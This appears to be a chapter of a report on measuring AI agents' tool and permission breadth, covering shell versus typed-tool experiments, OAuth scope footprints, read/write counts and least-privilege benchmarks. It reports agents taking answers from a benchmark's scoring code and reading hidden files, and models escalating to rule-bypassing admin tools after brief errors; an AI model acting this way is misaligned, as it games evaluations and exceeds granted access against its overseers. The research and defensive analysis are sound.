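In September 2026, Mak and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University published a direct comparison of a shell with typed tools. The first of their two task sets, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with a chat service, a file store, GitLab, a project tracker called Plane and 17 simulated coworkers. In one task, the agent screens CVs from the file store against hiring requirements in the chat. The benchmark has no typed tools for language models, so the researchers wrote 54 that act on the four services and six that act on local files, for a total of 60. They ran 174 tasks from this benchmark.

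The second benchmark, APEX-Agents, has 20 typed tools and 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent works on shared files, for instance to review a contract or value a company in a spreadsheet.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both attempted every task through five interfaces. The table gives the average scores in percent. On TheAgentCompany, the score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent reached, weighted by effort. On APEX-Agents, it is the share of marking criteria the agent met.

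| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that can only call the typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell only | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Shell and a folder for saving its own tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

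On TheAgentCompany, agents with only a shell outscored agents with the 60 typed tools by 24.5 points with Opus 4.8 and 21.8 points with GPT-5.5. Adding the typed tools to the shell changed the score by an average of −0.6 points (95 percent confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9). This is consistent with the shell already being able to do everything the typed tools did.

Mak and colleagues also wrote typed tools only for the operations that the tasks needed, and they note that the shell could reach other endpoints. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) extends the same simulated company and turns each endpoint of GitLab's API into a tool, which produces 1,085 tools, compared with 19 for GitLab in Mak and colleagues' list. For the chat service, *TheMCPCompany* has 520 tools, and Mak and colleagues have nine.

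Whether the shell could do everything the 60 tools could depends on its credentials, which Mak and colleagues don't list. The scripts their agents wrote suggest it had working access to all four services. In the interface with a folder for saved tools, the agents wrote scripts to replace each service's typed tools. They used a script for the file store, `owncloud_dav.py`, in 122 of the 348 runs and one for the chat service in 69. When agents reused saved scripts in later tasks, 94.0 percent of the calls succeeded with Opus 4.8 and 83.7 percent with GPT-5.5. The agents also wrote scripts with no close equivalent among the typed tools, such as one that reads text from scanned PDFs.

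During development, agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's public scoring code and read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. Nobody had planned for either behavior, and an assessor who listed only the 60 intended functions would have missed both. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the code and encrypted the files before the runs they report.

The shell's lead was much smaller on APEX-Agents, at 7.4 points for Opus 4.8 and 4.8 points for GPT-5.5. Mak and colleagues suggest that flexible code helps more with programming and moving between applications than with professional judgement. Under all five interfaces, agents failed mostly because they missed a requirement, misapplied a rule or gave a wrong number. The shell was also more restricted, with access to only some files, limits on execution, and environment variables, where programs often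 keep credentials, removed by the test system. An assessor therefore can't use the smaller gap to judge how much of the typed tools' work this shell could do.

The typed tools sometimes scored higher than the shell, in 15 of 348 paired runs on TheAgentCompany and 144 of 960 on APEX-Agents. Mak and colleagues don't name the tasks, and these results don't necessarily mean that only the typed tools could do them. Agents with both the shell and the typed tools also scored lower than agents with typed tools alone, in 13 pairs on TheAgentCompany and 132 on APEX-Agents. Those agents had every typed tool available, so most of their losses probably came from chance or from poor choices by the model.

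### What a task score can prove

Like the *MCPVerse* scores, these results measure skill and efficiency at least as much as breadth. The smallest of four models completed 10.2 percent of 500 software repairs with a shell-only version of Fan and colleagues' coding agent, and the largest completed 69.4 percent with the same version.

Scores can also change when the range of things an agent can do stays about the same. The full version of Fan and colleagues' agent has the shell and seven typed tools, and the shell can do most of what those tools do. Removing the seven lowered Mistral Medium 3.5's score from 68.6 to 45.4 percent on the software repairs, but raised it from 37.1 to 43.8 percent on 89 command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, 66 percent of the smallest model's shell-only runs ended with it trying to call a tool that was no longer there. Fan and colleagues add that the typed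 tools came with their own instructions and automatic checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools.

An agent can have access to thousands of tools and still fail. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues built 18,505 typed tools, including 16,837 for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, and let agents search for the ones they needed. For each Azure task, they wrote a script that solves it with these tools, so the agents had the tools to complete every task. Even the strongest models they tested in 2025 failed almost completely on the hardest Azure tasks. On ordinary office tasks, agents with typed tools scored 5.39 points higher than agents with a text-only browser. Typed tools can therefore lead to higher scores than a general-purpose tool, even when both can reach the same outcomes.

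If an agent creates a GitLab issue through a shell even once, we know that the shell can be used to create GitLab issues. A failure could mean that the shell can't produce the outcome, or only that the model didn't find a way to do it. The working scripts in Mak and colleagues' experiment are therefore stronger evidence of subsumption than the score of 69.4 percent, which averages successes and failures. The lack of any gain from adding the typed tools is weaker evidence, because the benchmark may not include a task that needs something only a typed tool can do.

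This also makes the test in the fourth step of the procedure easier to run. A person can write the command and run it in the agent's sandbox with the agent's credentials, without a benchmark or even a model. One working command per outcome is enough.

### When a typed tool stays on the list

A shell without network access can't call an outside service, but it may still make local file tools redundant. Suppose an agent has such a shell and the 60 typed tools from TheAgentCompany. If the shell has software for writing office documents, it can replace the six file tools. The 54 service tools remain, so the count falls from 61 entries to 55.

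With a network connection and full logins to all four services, the same 61 entries would reduce to one or two, depending on whether `owncloud_read_image` counts separately. A shell normally returns text, so a tool that shows the model a picture can add something. The agent that Schmid rebuilt around a shell also kept a media viewer.

A shell with network access also needs a credential for the service it calls. Without one, it can send a request to Zendesk, but Zendesk will reject it. The shell often lacks the credential because the typed tool's server holds it. If the server behind `get_ticket` runs outside the shell's sandbox, the agent never has the credential and can't make the same request from the shell, so `get_ticket` stays on the list.

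However, hiding the credential doesn't always have this effect. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the shell could read credentials from environment variables. They recommend keeping the credential in a proxy instead, a program between the shell and the service that adds it to each outgoing request. The agent then can't read the credential, but it can still send any request the credential allows. The shell can therefore still do everything the typed tools can, unless the proxy also blocks some requests.

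A shell may also be unable to change the application that runs the agent. Fan and colleagues' shell-only agent kept a tool called `update_plan`, which stores a task plan that the application adds to the model's input on later turns. Commands run inside the sandbox don't normally reach that part of the application.

The ticket assistant shows how much the result depends on the set-up. Suppose it has a shell as well as `search_tickets`, `get_ticket` and `reply_to_ticket`, and the server that runs these typed tools keeps its own Zendesk token.

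| What the shell has | Typed tools to strike out | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | None | 4 |
| Network access, no Zendesk token | None | 4 |
| Network access and a read-only token | `search_tickets`, `get_ticket` | 2 |
| Network access and a token that can read and write | All three | 1 |
| A proxy that adds a read-and-write token to every request | All three | 1 |

The number of entries left doesn't measure breadth. The assistant with a read-and-write token has one entry but can do more than the assistant without a token, which has four.

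## Working out how many operations each permission scope covers

An agent with a shell and a Zendesk token can send Zendesk any request the token allows. After removing redundant tools from the count, an assessor still has to find out which operations the token's scopes authorise. Counting the scopes isn't enough, because one scope may cover a single operation and another thousands.

### What the OAuth standard leaves open

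The OAuth 2.0 standard (Hardt, RFC 6749) defines a scope as a list of strings separated by spaces, and leaves their meaning to the server that issues the token. It has rules for writing the strings, such as which characters they may contain, but none for how much access one string should give, so one scope at Zendesk is not comparable with one scope at GitHub.

Even an empty scope list means different things on different services. If an application asks for a token without naming a scope, the standard lets the server apply its own default. A GitHub token with no scopes can only read public information, while Davidovich's instructions for Zendesk leave the scope field empty to give full access, yet a reviewer would record zero scopes for both.

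Scopes from one company can differ just as widely in how many operations they cover. Google offers 24 scopes for Classroom, its service for schools, and 11 of them have names ending in `readonly`. Apigee, Google's product for managing APIs, has a single scope, `cloud-platform`, which also works for many other Google Cloud services. Counting scopes therefore gives 11 for an agent that holds all the read-only Classroom scopes, but only one for an agent that can use `cloud-platform` to edit and delete data across Google Cloud.

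### GitHub's list of scopes

GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes 34 scopes. The `repo` scope gives read and write access to the code in public and private repositories (project folders hosted on GitHub). It also covers collaborators, invitations, webhooks (automatic messages to other systems) and commit statuses, which show whether a change to the code passed its tests. The `repo:status` scope covers only commit statuses. GitHub says an app needs it only when the user wants to share statuses without sharing the code.

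Suppose one agent holds three scopes, `repo:status`, `repo_deployment` and `repo:invite`. It can work with commit and deployment statuses and answer invitations, but it can't change any code. A second agent holds only one scope, `repo`, which lets it do all of this and change the code as well.

GitHub also removes redundant scopes before it saves a token. If an app requests `user`, `gist` and `user:email`, the token contains only `user` and `gist`, because `user` already includes access to the user's email addresses. The count falls from three to two without any loss of access. `user:email` adds no access here, although the OAuth standard describes each scope string as adding a further range of access.

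Removing redundant scopes makes GitHub's counts slightly more meaningful, but it doesn't correct for how many operations each scope covers. The `user:follow` scope, which lets an app follow and unfollow people, still counts the same as `repo`.

The assessor should take the list of scopes from the live token instead of the agent's configuration file, because the two can differ. The OAuth standard allows a server to grant less than the application asked for, and GitHub lets users edit the scopes after they have approved an app. GitHub's API responses list the token's current scopes in the `X-OAuth-Scopes` header and the scopes that the requested operation checks for in the `X-Accepted-OAuth-Scopes` header.

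### Turning scopes into a set of operations

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, treats each scope as a set of operations. M(s) is the set of operations that the provider's documentation lists for scope s. The footprint of a grant F is the union of these sets:

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over every scope s in F

An operation that several scopes authorise appears only once in the union. The number of operations in A(F) should replace the scope count.

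Providers often list the scopes that each operation accepts, rather than the operations that each scope covers. Google's *Use the Discovery API* describes a machine-readable document that Google publishes for each of its APIs. In one example, the entry for the `enable` method, which switches on a Google service for a project, lists `cloud-platform` and `service.management`. Either scope is valid for the method, and the developer chooses which to use. To find M(s), the assessor goes through all the methods and collects those that list s.

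The Gmail API is small enough to work through by hand. Google's April 2026 document for it lists six methods for drafts, six for labels and 11 for messages, not counting attachments. The table shows how many of these 23 methods each scope authorises.

| Scope | Drafts | Labels | Messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.send` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `gmail.metadata` | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| `gmail.labels` | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
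| `gmail.readonly` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| `gmail.compose` | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| `gmail.modify` | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |

Suppose an email assistant holds `gmail.send`, `gmail.compose` and `gmail.labels`, which cover 1, 7 and 6 operations respectively. These add up to 14, but `gmail.send` and `gmail.compose` both authorise the same method for sending a message, so the footprint is 13 operations.

A second assistant holds only `gmail.modify`. Its footprint is 21 operations, including all 13 of the first assistant's. The other eight let it read messages, add them to the mailbox, change their labels, and move them to and from the trash. Google describes `gmail.modify` as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account", so a reviewer who relied on that description would miss several of these abilities.

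The size of the footprint does much better than the scope count on the four tests for a figure of breadth. Adding `gmail.send` to `gmail.compose` leaves it at seven because `gmail.send` is redundant. Adding `gmail.labels` raises it to 13 because the agent gains new powers. However, the size doesn't separate reading from writing. `gmail.labels` and `gmail.readonly` both score six, although the first lets an agent create and delete labels and the second doesn't let it change any drafts, labels or messages.

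The footprint also only partly passes the repackaging test, because it changes when a provider divides one operation into several, though not when the provider divides one scope into several. Gmail, for example, has two methods that edit a label, `labels.patch` and `labels.update`, so its six label methods produce only five kinds of outcome. Small differences between footprints may therefore mean little, especially when the operations belong to different services.

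### Footprints across Google and Microsoft

Xu applied this approach to two large catalogues. The first covers 517 Google APIs with 23,852 methods, of which 23,603 list at least one scope. Of those, 46 percent accept more than one scope, and one method accepts 73.

The second catalogue is for Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft services such as Teams and device management. Microsoft publishes a file that links 919 permissions, its equivalent of scopes, to the endpoints they open. The file has separate entries for agents that act for a user with a work account, those that act for a user with a personal account, and applications that act without a signed-in user. Xu analysed the three modes separately, because a permission in one mode doesn't apply in another.

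In the Google data, 202 APIs have at least two scopes. Xu compared the pairs of scopes in these APIs.

| How the two scopes compare | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both cover exactly the same operations | 5,879 | 65.7% |
| Each covers something the other doesn't | 2,077 | 23.2% |
| One covers everything the other does, and more | 996 | 11.1% |
| Total | 8,952 | 100% |

In about two thirds of the pairs, an agent that held one scope would gain no operations in that API from adding the other, but its scope count would double. APIs with long scope lists dominate the total number of pairs, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of Google's scopes are redundant. The API with the method that accepts 73 scopes must have at least 73 scopes, which form 73 × 72 ÷ 2 = 2,628 pairs, or 29 percent of all pairs in the table. In 129 of the 202 APIs, at least two scopes differ in what they cover.

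Counting permissions is no more reliable in Microsoft Graph, where each permission adds one to the count regardless of how many endpoints it covers. For an application without a signed-in user, `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` covers 11 endpoints and `Directory.ReadWrite.All` covers 355. For an agent acting for a user with a work account, `DeviceManagementConfiguration.ReadWrite.All` covers 2,177. All three names end in `ReadWrite.All`, so readers can't infer the difference from the names either.

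Xu tested how well language models judge grants by their names. Six models from different companies each chose among grants that were all sufficient for a task. When the models saw only the names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations in 54.6 percent of 588 decisions. When Xu also showed them how many operations each grant covered, the figure rose to 79.9 percent. The models chose from a fixed list, which an agent wouldn't have when composing its own request. Still, the result is a good reason to put the number of operations next to each scope on an approval form.

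### When neither grant is smaller

An assessor often wants to know whether a smaller grant would have been enough, but method counts don't always show which grant is smaller. Suppose an agent only needs to list the labels in a Gmail mailbox. Both `gmail.labels` and `gmail.metadata` authorise this. Of the 23 methods in the example, `gmail.labels` covers six and `gmail.metadata` covers four. Switching from `gmail.labels` to `gmail.metadata` would lower the count and remove the power to create, delete and edit labels, but it would also let the agent list messages and read their headers.

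Two grants F and G are incomparable when neither footprint contains the other:

A(F) ⊈ A(G) and A(G) ⊈ A(F)

Scopes have to be compared by their footprints because their names can mislead. In Google's AdSense service, the `adsense` scope covers everything that `adsense.readonly` does, so `adsense.readonly` has the smaller footprint, although the names look like two separate items.

To measure how often incomparable grants occur, Xu defined a task T as a set of operations. A grant is sufficient if its footprint, A(F), contains every operation in T. For each operation in T, Xu listed the scopes that authorise it, then found the combinations with at least one scope from every list. A sufficient grant is minimal if no sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. If a task has two or more minimal grants with different footprints, it has no single smallest grant.

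| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application without a user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of two, three or five methods | 8,340 of each size | 3.4–4.0% |

The 33.3 percent comes from only eight tasks, so it is much less certain than the other Graph figures. Google's rates are about a tenth as high as Microsoft's, which Xu attributes to Google's finer scopes for each service.

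The minimal grants for one task can differ greatly in size, as four of Xu's examples show.

| Task | Operations in one minimal grant | Operations in another |
|---|---|---|
| Read information about a BigQuery project | 286 | 565 |
| List and create OAuth permission grants in Graph | 11 | 355 |
| Edit a message in a Teams channel | 6 | 265 |
| Manage Firebase projects | 248 | 12,247 |

Firebase is Google's platform for building apps, and the larger Firebase grant covers more than half of all the methods in Xu's Google data. Xu doesn't name the scopes, but the larger is probably `cloud-platform` and the smaller `firebase`. If so, the larger grant doesn't contain the smaller one because, according to Google's list of scopes, the API for Firebase Dynamic Links accepts `firebase` but not `cloud-platform`.

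Most gaps are smaller than this. Among the Google resource tasks with no single smallest grant, Xu found 24 distinct sets of competing grants. In the median set, the largest grant covers 2.0 times as many operations as the smallest. For Graph, the median ratio is 3.6 for work accounts and 3.1 for applications without a user. If Xu had counted every task separately, the Google median would be 49.4, the same as the ratio between the two Firebase grants, probably because many related Firebase tasks share that pair.

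A grant with fewer operations always gives less access if its footprint lies inside the other grant's. If neither footprint contains the other, the grant with fewer operations still allows some that the larger one doesn't. In the BigQuery example, the grant with 286 operations includes 144 that change data, compared with 61 in the grant with 565, but the larger grant reaches 27 services instead of 10. An assessor should show both options to whoever approves the agent, as Xu recommends, along with what each one covers.

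The provider could remove the choice by adding another scope. If two grants are both sufficient for a task, every operation in the task lies in their overlap, A(F) ∩ A(G). A scope that covered only the overlap would be smaller than either. In the Gmail example, this scope would allow listing and viewing labels, but not editing them or viewing messages. Xu found that 41 to 67 percent of incomparable pairs differ mainly in how finely the provider divided an area, and suggests that a scope of intermediate size could resolve them.

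The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with a few scopes and request more when a task needs them. This could in principle leave an agent with more access than the whole task requires. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight Google methods. When the agent took the narrowest scope available at each step, it ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 percent of cases. When it took the widest of the minimal options at each step, it ended with excess access in 5.5 percent. For Google's APIs, at least, the choice of scope at a single step matters more than the gradual accumulation of scopes.

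### What the number of operations leaves out

Xu built the tasks from the structure of the catalogues, for instance by grouping all the methods for one resource, rather than by observing agents at work. The 29.8 percent for Graph therefore describes Microsoft's permissions, and real agents may meet such tasks more or less often. The footprints of 11, 355 and 2,177 endpoints don't depend on the choice of tasks.

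A more serious problem is that tables of methods don't show which files or records a token can reach. Google's *Class DocsService.Scope* lists several scopes for apps that use Google Docs. `Drive` covers all of a user's Drive files, while `DriveFile` covers only the files that the person uses with that app. If a method for editing documents accepts both, it adds one operation to the footprint whichever scope the agent has, so the agent could gain access to thousands more files without changing the count.

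The same method can also return different information under different scopes. The Gmail method for fetching a message accepts both `gmail.metadata` and `gmail.readonly`, but it won't return the body of the email with `gmail.metadata` alone. Scopes can also differ in when they apply. Gmail has four scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside it. Two of them open the same methods for messages and attachments, but one applies when the user interacts with the add-on and the other applies whenever the add-on is running.

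Some scopes give an app more data than it needs. *OAuthHub*, a 2026 study of apps that connect to Google accounts, describes how the scheduling site Doodle fetches the titles and descriptions of calendar events, although it displays only the times when someone is free. The study suggests that Google's scopes are too broad for apps to request only the free times. The footprint would be the same size whether a calendar method returned full events or only their times.

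Scopes don't normally limit the arguments of a call either. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent transfer money but can't restrict it to sending $100 to Bob. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can specify the amount and the recipient, but each call then needs its own authorisation. An agent with ten such authorisations for small payments would have a higher count but much less power than an agent with one scope for unlimited transfers. Both agents' footprints would contain the same single operation.

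A footprint is also an upper limit, because a scope can't give an agent more access than the user has. If a user can't edit a repository, an agent with that user's `repo` token can't edit it either.

The method depends on what the provider publishes. Microsoft's file doesn't record cases where an endpoint needs two permissions together, so Xu assumed that any one listed permission was enough. Many other services publish less. Xu also tried 1,263 API descriptions from the public APIs.guru collection and found no task with competing minimal grants, mostly because the descriptions record how a program signs in but not what each credential allows. When that information is missing, the assessor has to read the written documentation or try requests in a test account. GitHub makes such tests easier because its replies list the scopes that each operation accepts.

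## Separating the power to write from the power to read

An agent with a footprint of six Gmail methods can use four write methods if its scope is `gmail.labels` but none if its scope is `gmail.readonly`, so the size of the footprint doesn't show whether the agent can change anything. Reporting reads and writes separately distinguishes the two scopes, as the fourth test for a measure of breadth requires.

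A write is any operation that changes state. Sending an email is a write because it creates a message. Fetching someone's private email is a read, however sensitive the contents are.

### Two permissions with less write power than one

Application registrations are the records that let programs sign in to an organisation's Microsoft services. In Microsoft Graph, an agent acting for a user with a work account could manage them with either of two minimal grants. Xu found that the grant with more permissions and more endpoints has far fewer writes.

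| Grant | Permissions | Endpoints | Writes | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 1 | 243 | 153 | 90 |
| `AppRegistration.Create` with `Directory.Read.All` | 2 | 297 | 20 | 277 |

The pair of permissions has about an eighth of the write power of `Application.ReadWrite.All` (20 ÷ 153 ≈ 0.13) and about three times as many reads. A reviewer who counted permissions or endpoints would still pick `Application.ReadWrite.All` as the smaller grant. A company that mainly fears unwanted changes would probably prefer the pair, and one that wants to limit what the agent can see might prefer the single permission.

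The two grants for BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets, show the same pattern. The `bigquery` scope covers 286 methods, 144 of which can write, while `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 methods, only 61 of which can write.

Some of the 61 writes under the read-only scope are probably reads that Xu's filter missed. Xu classified methods by their HTTP verb, the word such as `GET` or `POST` that opens a web request, and then filtered out the `POST` methods that looked like reads. Others of the 61 may create something small, such as a record of a query, even though the caller only wants data back. Xu doesn't list the methods, so an assessor who needs to know whether the scope can alter a company's data would have to check them one by one. The 144 writes under `bigquery` may also include some misclassified reads.

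### Where names and HTTP verbs mislead

Reading the documentation for every operation is the most reliable way to separate reads from writes, but it takes a long time for a grant with 297 endpoints, so most assessors will want a shortcut.

Checking names is the quickest way to separate read access from write access. `Directory.Read.All` and `get_ticket` are clear enough, but a reader can't tell from the names `gmail.labels` and `repo` that they allow changes. A tool's name can also become inaccurate if an update adds a write option.

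HTTP verbs are more systematic. `GET` normally fetches data, `POST` submits it, `PUT` and `PATCH` change it, and `DELETE` removes it. Counting every verb except `GET` as a write would give too high a total, because some `POST` requests only read. Google uses `POST` for read-only calls that need a request body, and Graph's `getMemberGroups` action is a `POST` that only looks up group memberships. GraphQL services usually accept every request as a `POST`, so the verb can't distinguish Block's `execute_readonly_query` from its `execute_mutation_query`.

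A request can also write when its verb suggests that it only reads. If a ticket service marks a ticket as seen whenever someone fetches it, a `GET` request changes the ticket. This is probably less common, since web standards reserve `GET` for fetching.

Some providers publish their own classification of actions. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, labels every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*). An assessor can treat List and Read as reads and the other three as writes. The same paper also covers GitHub's MCP server, where a token with the `repo` scope lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two tools, both read-only.

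### The read-only and destructive hints in MCP

MCP has its own labels for this purpose. In the current revision of the standard, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July, a developer can attach four hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference page for its Python library, defines the two that concern writing:

- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool doesn't modify its environment. The default is false.
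- `destructiveHint` is true if the tool may make destructive changes, and false if it only adds things. It applies only to tools that aren't read-only, and the default is true.

A tool without hints therefore counts as one that may write and destroy. These defaults are cautious, but many servers provide no hints, which makes the hints a poor basis for counting. The Zendesk server with eight read-only tools would appear to have eight destructive ones if its developer had left the hints out.

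`destructiveHint` is also easy to misread. It can correctly be false for a tool that posts replies to customers, because a reply only adds something. The tool still writes, so an assessor who counted only destructive tools would miss it.

Each tool has only one value for each hint, even when a developer has merged several tools into it. Microsoft's single `azure` tool can't truthfully be labelled read-only if any of the 276 tools behind it writes, so the hint doesn't show which functions only read, such as listing subscriptions. The assessor should instead classify each of the separate lines that the counting rule produces.

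The biggest weakness is that the tool's developer supplies the hints and the protocol doesn't check them. A dishonest developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

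An outside server's hints can still help an assessor. Developers have little reason to pretend that a read-only tool can write, so an explicit "not read-only" hint is fairly credible. A read-only hint needs checking, for instance by running the tool in a test account and looking for changes.

Some set-ups keep writes out of the tool list. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the protocol, advises developers to separate write paths from read paths. Its example is GitHub's agentic workflows, which run the MCP server in read-only mode and send writes through a separate job with its own permissions. An assessor who looked only at the server would find no writes, so the assessor should list the job separately.

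### A procedure for splitting the list

1. Use the provider's own read and write classes where it publishes them. Otherwise, start from the HTTP verbs.
2. Read the description of each `POST` operation and move those that only return data to the reads.
3. For each typed tool, check the description and the arguments. If any option changes something, count the tool as a write.
4. For a general-purpose tool, use the reads and writes that its credentials authorise, and add any changes it can make to local files.
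5. Count anything unclear as a write, and report how many entries this affects.

### When the measures disagree

Xu scored competing minimal grants on four measures: the number of operations, writes, and services within reach, and whether the grant includes any administrative operation. Two measures conflict when one grant is smaller by the first measure and a different grant is smaller by the second.

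| Data | Pairs of grants | Share with a conflict | Share when each distinct pair counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 150 | 28.7% | 22.6% |
| Graph, user with a work account | 565 | 23.4% | 30.7% |
| Graph, application without a user | 363 | 15.7% | 23.7% |

The last column corrects for pairs that appear in several tasks. With or without this correction, roughly a sixth to a third of the pairs have no single ranking. The table includes only pairs in which neither grant contains the other, so the rates would be lower for pairs of grants in general.

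The grant with fewer operations has more writes in 12.7 percent of the Google pairs and in 8.1 and 5.2 percent of the pairs in the two Graph modes, which is less often than the table might suggest. The application-registration example is therefore unusually sharp, but an assessor can't recognise such cases without counting the writes.

Misclassified `POST` requests make little difference to the overall result. When Xu counted every verb other than `GET` as a write, the share of Google pairs with a conflict rose only from 28.7 to 29.3 percent.

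### Privilege levels as a single score

A single privilege level could replace the separate counts. Microsoft already gives almost every Graph permission a `privilegeLevel` from 1 to 4. Xu gave each grant the level of its highest-level permission and checked how often two grants had the same level.

| Graph mode | Ties where neither grant contains the other | Ties where one grant contains the other |
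|---|---|---|
| User with a work account | 67.4% | 61.0% |
| Application without a user | 74.4% | 61.1% |

The levels fail to separate most pairs of competing grants. They do almost as badly on pairs where one grant is plainly larger, so the problem is largely that four levels are too few for 919 permissions. For instance, `Directory.ReadWrite.All` and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` are both at level 4, although the first covers 355 endpoints and the second covers 11.

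Another problem with taking the highest level is that an agent with one level 3 permission stays at level 3 when it gains another in a different area, even though it has new powers. The level therefore fails the third test for a measure of breadth.

Google has no official levels, so Xu built a five-level scale from HTTP verbs and method names. Between 90.7 and 98.7 percent of competing Google grants tied, depending on the version of the scale.

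Privilege levels have two advantages over counts. A manager can understand "level 4 of 4" immediately, whereas "243 endpoints, 153 of them writes" needs some explanation. Levels also show how powerful the strongest permission is.

They also work well in a collection of tools built around them. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) creates 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, and sorts them into five levels from observation to bulk or administrative control. By design, each request has one skill at the lowest sufficient level. Reviewers agreed with 193 of 200 sampled labels, and most of the seven disputes were about whether one coarse tool or several fine ones gave less access. The same difficulty often makes Graph permissions incomparable.

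*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that also relies on a clear difference in privilege between tools. The researchers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. That is reasonable for testing models, but an assessor can't discard the ambiguous permissions in a real catalogue.

People may find it easier to agree on whether a tool can write than on its exact privilege level. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label all 3,264 tools in ToolPrivBench as read, write or administer. An independent rater labelled 150 of them and agreed on 82 percent. Of the 27 disagreements, 20 were between write and administer, so at most seven were about whether a tool could write. The result comes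 from only one rater, but it favours a simple read/write split over a longer scale.

### Whether agents choose the smaller power

An agent with both a narrow tool and a broad one can do everything the broad one allows. Reviewers may still hope that the model will use the narrow tool whenever it is enough, and several experiments have tested whether models do this.

Li and colleagues gave ten models 600 requests and asked them to pick one skill for each request from a list of descriptions. The models didn't see the skills' privilege levels and had no instruction to prefer less access. They failed on 35.5 to 52.7 percent of requests, nearly always by picking a skill with more privilege than necessary. The failure rate was 3.3 to 16.7 percent when the request made the necessary access clear, and 75.3 to 87.3 percent when the wording implied a wider scope than the user needed.

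In a second test, the models received a skill and chose tools for it. They failed on 45.2 to 66.6 percent of 1,543 requests. This test counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even one at the same privilege level, so it probably overstates how often models choose more powerful tools.

ToolPrivBench also tests how models respond when lower-privilege tools temporarily fail. Each of its 544 scenarios has three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, and a second call works. Yang and colleagues recorded how often a model used a higher-privilege tool within five turns before it had tried all three lower-privilege tools.

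In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, called `submit_advisor_enrollment` and got a message that the service was briefly unavailable. It then called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which bypasses the enrolment rules, instead of retrying.

Six of the 11 models in the main test chose a higher-privilege tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this choice more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool in five scenarios straight away, in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 after trying two.

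Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent.

Models do much better when told to minimise access. Xu offered six models a mixture of minimal and larger grants for 285 Graph tasks and asked for the one that added the least authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions, but picked the grant with the fewest writes in only 73.1 percent. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another option was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one. A benchmark that checks only whether the chosen grant was minimal would miss nearly all of these poor choices.

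Xu's models had a fixed list of grants and no errors to deal with. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues used the ToolPrivBench scenarios to test whether labels help an agent in the middle of a task. They labeled each tool's description with its class and a cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools, alone and with the labels. The table shows the results for two of the eight models, in percent of scenarios. "Early use" means using a higher-privilege tool before trying all the others, and "safe completion" means finishing the task without any higher-privilege tool.

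| What the model received | Qwen3.5-397B, early use | Qwen3.5-397B, safe completion | GPT-5.2, early use | GPT-5.2, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 50.9 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 52.4 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 39.5 | 1.5 | 68.9 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 65.8 |

Labels halved early use for Qwen3.5-397B but barely changed safe completion. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one lower-privilege tool and then switched to a higher-privilege one. With labels, it tried each of the three lower-privilege tools once, got an error each time, and then used the same higher-privilege tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

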